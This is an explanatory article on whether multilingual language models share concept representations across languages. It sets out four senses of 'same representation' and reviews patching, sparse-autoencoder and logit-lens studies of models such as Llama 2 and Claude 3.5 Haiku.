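# Whether multilingual training makes language models represent concepts the same way in every language

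## What it means for two languages to share a concept inside a model

A multilingual language model is a computer program that has learned from text in many languages to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants run on such models, and a person can ask one the same question in English, Hindi or Finnish. Inside the model, a concept such as "unemployment insurance" might correspond to one pattern of numbers that appears whatever language the question is in, or to several patterns, one per language, that lead to similar answers. Researchers disagree about which description fits. They disagree partly about how models work and partly about what "the same representation" means. The term has at least four meanings in this literature, and two languages can share a representation in one sense but not the others.

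### From text to internal states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models and can look arbitrary. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, the successive processing steps between input and output. Each layer adds its own result to the list it received. A token's list at a given layer is its internal state (the technical name is residual-stream activation). Within a layer, a token's state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at "bank" can differ depending on whether the words before it were about rivers or loans.

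After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again to get the next. Researchers can also apply this last conversion to a state from a middle layer to see which tokens that state is closest to, a method called the logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues caution that it shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model later uses.

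It is not obvious which internal state to examine for a concept, because a concept can span several tokens. "Unemployment insurance" takes at least two tokens in English, while German uses a single long compound that different models split differently. Researchers commonly use the state at the last token of the phrase, because it can include information from all the earlier tokens. A concept representation is the pattern in the internal states that stands for the concept and that the model uses in later computation. The definition includes later use because a pattern can be present in a state without affecting anything the model does.

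Training determines the settings that govern all these steps. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the settings so that the right tokens would have scored a little higher. Pretraining on many languages can simply mean doing this on a mixed pile of text. Google's multilingual BERT, an early example that predicted missing words instead of next ones, learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Because these differ hugely in size, its developers sampled small languages more often than their share of the text and large ones less often, as *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) describes. Their method, exponential smoothing, raises each share to a power below one and rescales the results. If the power is 0.7, for example, a language with a thousandth of another's text is sampled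 about 126 times less often instead of a thousand times less often. The developers supplied no parallel data (texts with the same content in two or more languages). Such training doesn't directly reward a model for treating "dog" and "Hund" alike, so any sharing that appears is a by-product of learning to predict.

### Two tools for looking inside

A model's internal state can be thousands of numbers long, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. Many interpretability researchers instead study features, which are directions in the space of internal states. A feature often has a recognisable meaning, and a given state can contain it strongly, weakly or not at all. A high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model may use more features than its states have numbers.

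To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small two-step network attached to a chosen layer. Its encoder turns a state into a much longer list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list:

state ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training penalises the rebuilding error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's own summary of the work for general readers shows it active on passages in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and on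 a photograph of the bridge. When the researchers turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affects the model's behaviour as well as responding to the topic.

The bridge is a rather easy example because it is a single object with a proper name, whereas what "unemployment insurance" means varies by country. The method is also approximate. The autoencoders in Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the internal states, so the features may have missed as much as 35%. Some features cross languages, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies others that are active mostly in one language, chiefly in middle to late layers.

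Activation patching tests what a model's internal state does by replacing part of it with a state taken from another input and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" among the technique's other names. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrites the model's state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that one state was enough to change the answer. In their demonstration, a patch at layer 20 had this effect, although the logit lens ranked "France" first for the transplanted state and "Paris" only third.

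If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else, and the experimenter has to try other layers and tokens. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised networks that patching one place at a time cannot detect certain interactions between places, even if every place is tested. To study multilingual models, experimenters use the same method with two inputs in different languages.

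### Four senses of "the same representation"

The question goes back to word vectors, a simpler technology that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish word vectors separately, each on text in its own language, and noticed that the words for the numbers one to five were arranged similarly in both. They fitted a linear map between the two spaces on the 5,000 most frequent words and tested it on the next 1,000. With several billion words of training text, the correct Spanish word ranked first in 53% of cases and in the top five in 75%. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, further trained Multilingual BERT to label parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in Urdu. It then labelled Hindi with 91% accuracy, although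 the two languages use different scripts and it had seen no labelled Hindi. Using something learned in one language in another is called cross-lingual transfer. It was uneven, and a model trained on the task in English reached only 49% accuracy on Japanese. The researchers also compared the model's internal states for 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. After they added the average difference between the two languages to an English sentence's state, its nearest German neighbour was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers.

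Mikolov and colleagues had to supply a map between the languages, while the Urdu-trained labeller worked on Hindi without one. A toy example shows why this difference is real. Suppose each internal state is just two numbers and there are only two concepts. In language A, "dog" is (1, 0) and "law" is (0, 1). In language B, "dog" is (0, 1) and "law" is (−1, 0).

#### Geometric similarity

Two languages are geometrically similar when their concepts have the same pattern of distances, even if the concepts lie in different directions. The toy languages meet this standard exactly, because the distance from "dog" to "law" is √2 in both. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves A's two points onto B's.

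With thousands of concepts and imperfect matches, researchers need a score. One is the orthogonal Procrustes fit, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write in this form:

misfit = min ‖RQ − R′‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

R is a table with one row per concept, holding the states from language A, and R′ is the same table for language B. The condition on Q restricts it to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. One rotates or reflects A's points to bring them as close as possible to B's, then measures the remaining difference. The best Q is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of RᵀR′, a standard factorisation of a matrix. Mikolov and colleagues had allowed any linear map, including ones that stretch and shear. Later researchers allowed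 only rotations and reflections, a step that *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces* (2018) traces to work by Xing and others in 2015. This restriction makes the test stricter, since a map that can stretch and shear can make two spaces look more alike than they are.

For the toy languages the misfit is zero. If B's "law" moves from (−1, 0) to (0, −1), the two concepts lie in opposite directions in B, at a distance of 2, but remain at right angles in A. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so none of them can match the two languages exactly. The best one leaves each concept 45 degrees off, with a misfit of about 1.08. No choice of coordinates would remove this misfit, because the relation between "dog" and "law" differs between the languages.

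The other common score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For each language, one subtracts the average state and tabulates how similar every concept is to every other. CKA measures how closely the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, without matching A's points to B's directly. Rotating one language's states, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high score on the standard, linear version of CKA implies a good Procrustes fit once one allows for overall size.

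CKA needs at least three concepts to be informative. With two, subtracting the average always leaves a pair of mirror-image points, so the score is 1 even after "law" has moved. If "law" is put back and "tax" is added at (−1, 0) in A and at (0, −1) in B, where the quarter turn would carry it, CKA is 1. If "dog" and "law" then trade places in B, CKA falls to 0.7. Two of the three concepts are now in the wrong place, so a reported CKA of 0.7 between two languages doesn't by itself show that most concepts match.

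#### Coordinate alignment

Two languages are aligned in their coordinates when they encode a concept along the same directions, so that whatever reads it in one language reads it in the other. The simplest check on a pair of states u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the original toy example, A's "dog" is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. This measure shows no similarity between the two words for "dog", even though the geometry of the two languages matches perfectly.

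Suppose a classifier trained on A subtracts the second number from the first and answers "dog" if the result is positive and "law" if it is negative. It is always right on A. On B it computes −1 for both words and labels both "law", so it gets "law" right only by luck. Every later layer of a model in effect reads the states in this way, so the model's behaviour depends on whether the coordinates align, not just on whether the shapes match.

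Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, draw the same distinction between geometric similarity and coordinate alignment. They test for alignment by training a linear reader on one language's states and running it, without refitting, on another's. They also point out that measures that ignore rotation, such as CKA and the Procrustes fit, cannot detect alignment. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the difference in real models by searching for translations before and after a rotation. They used 4,397 noun concepts with entries in seven languages, fitting the rotation on 3,000 and testing it on the rest. Correct translations before the rotation suggest coordinate alignment, while any gain afterwards reflects geometric similarity that the search could not use in the model's original coordinates.

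Cosine similarity can also mislead, because a large component common to every state in the model can make even unrelated concepts look similar. Adding (10, 10) to all four toy vectors shows the effect. The distances stay the same, but the cosine between the two "dog" vectors rises from 0 to 0.995. The cosine between A's "dog" and B's "law", which pointed in opposite directions, rises from −1 to 0.995 as well. A high cosine between translations therefore means little without the cosine between unrelated concepts for comparison.

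#### The same features active

With a sparse autoencoder one can ask which features a concept switches on in each language. If S is the set of active features in language A and T the set in language B, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

that is, the number of features active in both languages divided by the number active in at least one. If "dog" switches on four features in each language and three are common to both, J is 3/5. The numbers run lower than intuition suggests. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, let at most 128 features be active at a time. If two languages have half of a full 128 in common, their overlap is 64 out of 192, or one third. That is still far above chance, since two random sets of 128 from a dictionary of 8,192 features would have about two members in common.

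A dictionary for the toy model could have one feature for each of the four compass directions. "Dog" would then activate "east" in language A and "north" in language B, so the overlap would be zero. Counting shared features therefore tests coordinate alignment one feature at a time. The measure is coarse because it counts a feature as shared even if it is barely active in one language and strongly active in the other. Features that are active on nearly any text also raise the score, even though they have nothing to do with the concept.

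#### Interchangeability

Two languages' representations of a concept are interchangeable if swapping one for the other doesn't change what the model does. The natural test is activation patching. Researchers run a sentence in language A, replace the model's internal state for a concept with the state for the same concept in language B, and compare the next-token probabilities with and without the swap. In the toy model, B's "dog" is (0, 1), which is exactly A's "law", so after the swap the model would continue a sentence in A about a dog as though it were about a law. The test covers only the output the researchers measure, so a swap that doesn't affect the next token might still change what the model writes three paragraphs later.

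The four senses form only a partial order from weakest to strongest. Two languages that produce identical states meet all four. Languages aligned along every direction, with equal strengths, are also geometrically similar. But if they share only a few directions, anything that reads only those directions will work in both languages even though the rest of the geometry differs. Interchangeability is usually the hardest standard to meet because it depends on everything that later layers do with a state. Yet two quite different states can be interchangeable if later layers ignore the part in which they differ. Klabunde and colleagues make the general point that similar outputs can come from different representations, and that seemingly similar representations can lead to different outputs. Bogdanov and Huang compared CKA, shared features and swaps in five models and likewise found that a gain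 in one does not guarantee a gain in another. All four senses concern internal states, so a researcher who can see only a model's answers cannot check any of them directly.

### Three views

One view is that concepts are independent of language, so a model processes text using features common to all languages until late layers turn the result into a particular language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) report this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for models that they trained on different mixtures of languages. A second view is that languages share concepts but these are centred on English, so a model answers a question in Hindi or Finnish using representations closer to English than to the language of the question. A third view is that each training language affects the concepts themselves, so the concept of "law" that a model learns from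 Finnish text overlaps with the one it learns from English text but is not identical to it.

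## The view that concepts are independent of language

If concepts are independent of language, a model's internal state for a word splits into a part that depends only on the concept and a part that depends only on the language:

state(C, L) ≈ concept(C) + language(L)

Here C is a concept, such as "book", and L is a language. Alternatively, a model could have a separate representation of "book" for each language and learn how to convert between them for each pair of languages. Both kinds of model could translate equally well, so correct translations don't show which kind a model is. But if the representation is the sum of C and L, researchers should be able to intervene in the model to change the concept without changing the language, or the reverse.

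### One patch, step by step

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* using activation patching on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. The model's task was to translate a single word. Each prompt contained five example translations, such as English "computer" beside French "ordinateur", followed by a new word, the name of the output language and an opening quotation mark. The model's next token should then begin the translation.

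Each trial uses two translation prompts, such as one for translating "book" from German into Italian and one for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The experimenters run the book prompt and copy the internal state at its last token, the opening quotation mark, after a chosen layer. They then run the lemon prompt, overwrite the state at the same token and layer with the copy, and let the model finish. They do this for each layer in turn, with 200 pairs of prompts.

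After a copy from layers 0 to 11, the model still favoured the Chinese word for "lemon". A copy from layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and a copy from layer 17 or later produced "libro", Italian for "book".

The last token's state probably acquires the output language before the concept. At layer 12, the copied state already contains "answer in Italian" but not yet "book". The patched run therefore switches to Italian but still picks up "lemon" from the French word earlier in its own prompt. A few layers later, the copied state also contains the concept, so the whole answer changes. The "limone" effect was smaller in some other models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B), which suggests that the two kinds of information arrive closer together in those models.

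Dumas and colleagues patched a different token to change the concept while keeping the language. They took the state at the last token of the German word for "book" and wrote it over the state at the last token of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" if the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15. Patches that began later had no effect, apparently because the model had already copied the relevant information from the word to the end of the prompt.

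So concept and language can vary separately. This doesn't rule out language-specific concepts, because a model with a German representation of "book" and a learned mapping from German to Chinese would pass the same test.

### A concept averaged over several languages

To separate the two possibilities, Dumas and colleagues patched in an average. They ran five prompts that all asked for a translation of "book", with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. They then averaged the five states and put the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt about the lemon. If the sum above is right, averaging leaves the concept part as it was and blends only the language parts:

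average state ≈ concept(C) + average of language(L)

The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability with the average than with a single language's state. If every language had its own concept of "book", the average would mix five different concepts, and no language-specific route to Chinese should work well on it. Averaging also raised the probability in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. Averaging over five different sets of German-to-Italian examples did not, so the gain seems to come from the variety of languages. The model could also write a definition from an averaged state, and its definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when prompted with the word itself, or slightly closer.

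This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, but it has two problems. One is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore came from a prompt containing the Chinese word for the concept, which may have made the Chinese answer easier.

The other problem is more general. Suppose the true formula has a third term, for whatever is peculiar to "book" in German or "book" in Russian:

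state(C, L) ≈ concept(C) + language(L) + remainder(C, L)

Averaging shrinks this remainder. If the remainders in different languages are unrelated and of similar size, averaging over k languages leaves a remainder about 1/√k as large, or a little under half for five languages. An averaged state can therefore work well even when each language has its own version of the concept, because averaging removes much of the difference between versions. The experiment is good evidence that the languages have a common core for "book" and that the model can use it. But it provides little evidence about the size of the remainder, which is what matters for the view that each language marks its concepts. Dumas and colleagues allow that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways than they tested. They also note that they used only very simple concepts, and none like the German "Waldeinsamkeit",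 the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### The same test at 26 points in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging test to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. The team used more concepts than Dumas and colleagues, with 256 pairs drawn from 398 nouns that human translators had put into each language. They removed the problem with Chinese by leaving English and both languages of the prompt being patched out of their main average. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, the average covered 42 ordered pairs of other languages.

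The researchers illustrate the method with the concepts MILL and SKIRT. The model has to translate "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt", into French. They replace the state at the end of "seelik" with an average of states for "mill" from a Spanish-to-English prompt and a Polish-to-Russian one. If the model answers "moulin", the French word for "mill", it has used a concept that came from neither Estonian nor French. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since words like "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

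For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word about as accurately as the unpatched model did when asked to translate it, or more accurately. This held across the checkpoints, the first of which came after about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early. In the earliest checkpoints, however, the model often copied the input word instead of translating it, so its unpatched accuracy was not hard to match.

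They also tried states from a task in which the model copies English words. These states worked best at first for answers in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian, the average over other languages did as well or better. This was despite English making up half of the training data for most of pretraining, which might be expected to make its concepts the best developed. The result is hard to explain if the model reaches a concept in other languages only through its English version.

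#### Dependence on the data

Unpatched translation was better for languages with larger shares of the training data. Spanish and French each made up about 6% of the data, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. Swahili and Welsh were absent, and unpatched translation mostly failed for them. Patching made the input language matter much less, as expected, because the patch overwrites the input word's state. But the output language still mattered, and the gains from patching were largest for answers in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that this reflects how well each output language is aligned with the shared concepts. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree, and a model can have a shared concept of "mill" that it expresses more reliably in English than in Russian.

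Word frequency also mattered. Under patching, the model got frequent words right early in training and almost never got some of the rarest ones right. For the rarest concepts, patching made translation from French and Spanish worse than it was without patching. A phrase like "unemployment insurance" is much rarer than "book", so success with everyday nouns may overstate how well rarer concepts are shared across languages.

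#### What the improved scores meant

Native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian then checked the patched model's answers by hand and found that some of the apparent gains had little to do with better translation. French "avocat", for instance, means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model could answer "avocado" when the answer key had "attorney", but with the averaged state it answered "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging over many languages removes the "avocado" meaning. Patching similarly changed the translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". It also made the model less likely to copy the source word. The unpatched model left French "tour" as "tour", but the patched model translated it as "tower".

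The score can therefore rise because the patch indicates which sense is meant, or that the task is to translate. This weakens the claim that an averaged concept works better than an ordinary one, and the same effects may account for some of the gain that Dumas and colleagues reported. These effects don't change the more basic finding that a state built from other languages can produce the right word. Even the wrong answers were more often partly right than completely wrong. Annotators counted an answer as partly right if it was, for example, a more general word ("drink" for "liquor"), a related one ("dress" for "skirt") or the right word in the wrong grammatical form.

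Körner and colleagues repeated the test on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, with English as the output language, and it worked in both. Apertus's training data covers 1,811 languages, while OLMo-2's is an English corpus that probably contains other languages by accident. In OLMo-2, however, the English copying states generally did better than the multilingual average, so how language-independent the concepts look may depend on the training mixture.

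### From single nouns to whole sentences

Both patching studies used single nouns, which are about the simplest things to translate. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used whole sentences to study attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They gave models five example translations followed by a sentence to translate, and corrupted the examples in two ways. In one version, the example translations had the right meaning but were in a mixture of wrong languages, and in the other, they were random sentences in the right language. For each version, they restored the heads one at a time to their average output on good examples and measured how much the model's prediction of the correct next token recovered.

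Fewer than 1% of the attention heads made a marked difference, and mostly different heads mattered for language and for meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, which means that about 23% of the heads in each group were also in the other. The groups are therefore largely separate, though they overlap more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. When the researchers added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group, the model translated about as well without instructions as with them. The average outputs of the meaning heads also worked in other translation directions with little loss.

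All 20 translation directions in the study had English on one side, so it could not show whether the same heads are used to translate, for example, Hindi into Japanese. The added vectors were averages over many sentences, so they contain something like the instruction to preserve meaning rather than the meaning of any one sentence.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied how a model represents the content of particular sentences. They chose sentences that the model translates into English well from one language but badly from another, such as well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the state at the last token of the Hindi prompt into the Kashmiri run. As a control, they copied in the state from a different Hindi sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the effects of the two states began to differ clearly at layer 17. The state from the same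 sentence raised the translation's score by 1.79 points on a measure of textual overlap with a human translation, while the state from the different sentence lowered it by 2.35. So by that layer the state carries something about the particular sentence that can improve the translation from Kashmiri.

The effect is small, and both runs were going to answer in the same language, so the patch could have carried over a partly formed English sentence instead of a language-neutral meaning. The model's default towards English had already appeared a layer or so earlier. Qian and Scherrer also patched a multiple-choice reading test and found a larger effect. Patching at layer 17 raised accuracy from 22% to 71% on questions the model had got wrong in one language and right in another, while states from unrelated questions left it at about chance. But the answer was a letter from A to D, which is the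 same in every language, so the patched state may have contained little more than the letter.

### Grammatical concepts

Grammar is a harder case for the view than nouns, because languages differ in which grammatical categories they have. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages. It compares Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was built for those 23 languages.

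For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the category from the model's internal states at layer 16, the middle of the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. For some categories, the Jaccard overlap between languages reached 50%, which means about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most categories, despite their very different training mixtures.

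The researchers then removed features to see whether the classifiers depended on the shared ones. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average score of the classifiers for Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Influence in two languages is a weak test of whether a feature is multilingual, but removing only the quarter of these features that were influential in the most languages had almost the same effect, lowering the average to 64%. The classifiers thus relied mostly on a fairly small set of widely shared features.

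The method may overstate how much languages share, because the autoencoders learned their features from The Pile, a collection of mostly English text. An autoencoder trained on little Finnish is unlikely to learn a feature for a Finnish case ending, so the count could miss features specific to Finnish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders could rebuild the model's states for other languages reasonably well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Harrasse and colleagues argue that fair comparisons need interpretability tools trained on equal amounts of each language.

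An outside classifier can use a feature to detect the past tense even if the model does not use that feature to write in the past tense. To test whether the model itself uses such features, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate among English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single shared feature to a chosen value. This was often enough to change, for example, a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. But for some categories, one feature was often not enough. The researchers usually had to push the feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text, and the output sometimes broke down, for example into endless repetition. They also had to tune the value for each concept and language. A direction that works in every language but at different strengths would fit coordinate alignment better than full interchangeability.

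A shared feature for gender also can't mean quite the same thing in every language, because the same noun is often masculine in one language and feminine in another. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to assume that concepts in models trained mostly on English lean towards the way English handles them.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

All the models so far are open, so anyone can study their internal states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had access to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all layers. It reproduces the calculations that each layer performs on a single token, rather than rebuilding a state, and uses features in place of the model's own less readable units. This let them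 trace which features raise or lower which others on the way to an answer, and draw the result as a graph.

Researchers gave a language model a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Graphs of how the model's features interacted were very similar across the three languages. Features for small size became active at the word "small" or its translation, and features for opposites became active at the end of the prompt. Together these activated features for large size. Other features tracked the language of the text and made the right word in that language more likely.

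The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers pruned minor features. So even in a simple, well-chosen example, a feature can be active in every language but matter much more to the answer in some of them.

Three swaps tested the picture:

| What the researchers replaced | Replacement | Result |
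|---|---|---|
| Features for opposites | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for small size | Features for heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for the prompt's language | Features for a different language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are more informative because they are evidence of coordinate alignment. Features taken from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese without any mapping between the languages.

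Lindsey and colleagues set the new features in the synonym swap to six times their strength in the original synonym prompt, and the swap took effect only at about four times. The chosen features may be only part of what the model uses to represent "synonym", so they have to be strengthened to make up for the rest. Alternatively, such large values may push the model into behaviour that would never occur naturally. The threshold was about the same in all three languages, and the model gave sensible words, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

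This example may not be typical of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. They describe the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. They also find that English is privileged in the model as the default output language.

### How much of the model is shared

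To look beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues measured how many of the same features are active when the model reads a text in two languages. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They then computed the Jaccard overlap for each layer and pair of languages, and did the same with unrelated paragraphs for comparison.

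Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more widely shared. One would expect this pattern if early layers deal with the words of a particular language, middle layers with meaning, and late layers with choosing words again. But the overlap was partial even in the middle layers. Some of the difference could be noise, since a feature counts as different if it is barely active in one version and falls just short of active in the other. The overlap may also be overstated, because a model's own translations may follow the original more closely than a human translator's would, which would make the two versions more alike.

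The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the larger model shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages. This large difference comes from comparing just two models, which may differ in more than size. The summary concludes only that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages.

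Harrasse and colleagues found a similar rise and fall across layers in models small enough for them to train from scratch. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over five languages: English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity that fall in each language, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is split evenly between two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. In models with 12 layers, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. This happened whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. It also happened in a model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. That result is important for the view because it means that a common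 space can form without English. In a model with only four layers, the scores were similar throughout.

The sharing was uneven across kinds of words. Harrasse and colleagues traced how their models predict particular words and found dense groups of multilingual features in the middle layers for calendar terms and other content words. The routes to determiners, such as "the" and "a", were largely specific to one language. Some links between meanings were also specific to one language. In the model with 20% English, certain Arabic features connected "qalb", the word for "heart", with its older sense of change or transformation, which the English word doesn't have.

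## The view that shared concepts are centred on English

A model could share its concepts between languages and still keep them closer to English than to any other language. On this view, a model answering a question in Chinese works in a space closer to English through most of its layers and moves to Chinese only in the last ones. This would be unsurprising, because most models learn mainly from English text. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024).

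People often describe this as the model "thinking in English", which can mean at least three things. The first is that decoding the states of the middle layers early produces English words. The second is that English is the easiest output for a model to reach, so an answer in Chinese needs an extra push away from English. The third is that English usage shapes the concepts themselves, so that a model's concept of "law" follows the English word even when the text is in Finnish. Any of these could be true without the others. Most of the evidence concerns early decoding, but the influence of English usage would matter most for the content of an answer.

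### Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last

The main tool here is the logit lens, which applies a model's last conversion, from a state to token probabilities, to a middle layer. The conversion uses a learned list of numbers, u, for each token in the vocabulary. The product of this list and the state h is the token's score:

p(token t) = exp(uₜ · h) / sum of exp(uₛ · h) over all tokens s

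States have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can put a state from layer 15 into this formula as easily as one from layer 32.

A toy example shows what the lens can miss. Suppose a state has three numbers, and the vocabulary has only two words: "flower", whose list is (2, 0, 0), and its Chinese equivalent, whose list is (1, 1, 0). The state (1, 0, 5) gives "flower" a score of 2 and the Chinese word a score of 1, which become probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the state looks English. But its largest number, the 5, has no effect on either score. That number might encode that the answer has to be in Chinese, and a later layer could use it to change the other two. The lens shows only which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

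The lens also cannot show that a state belongs to no language. Nearly every word in the vocabulary belongs to some language, so even a neutral concept of a flower will be closest to one language's word for it, or to a meaningless symbol. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the lens to Japanese, therefore treats its results as suggestive rather than causal.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

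Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. In their main task, the prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word to translate. The prompts contained no English. They chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English equivalent, so they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at each layer.

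When the model translated French "fleur" into Chinese, the early layers gave neither "flower" nor the Chinese word. "Flower" was the top prediction in the middle layers, and the Chinese word replaced it near the end. On average, the probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle layer, and that of the Chinese word jumped in the last five layers. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes and in a task where the model filled in a missing word. The researchers avoided the tuned lens, a version with extra training to predict the model's final output from a middle state, because it would have learned to turn an English-like state into the Chinese answer and so hidden the effect.

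They then asked how much of each state the lens could see at all. Their measure, token energy, compares the angles between a state and the tokens' lists with the angles among those lists:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, uₜ) over tokens / average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over pairs of tokens

If E is 1, the state is about as close to the tokens as they are to one another. In the largest model, E stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and rose to 0.3 in the last ten layers, as the decoded word switched from English to Chinese. So while the lens decoded English words, much of the state pointed in directions mostly unrelated to the next word.

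Wendler and colleagues therefore reject the idea that Llama 2 literally translates into English and then works from the translation. They suggest that a state in the model's middle layers stands for a concept and lies near all the words that could express it, with the English word nearest because the model has seen so much English. In their account, the model's common language consists of concepts biased towards English.

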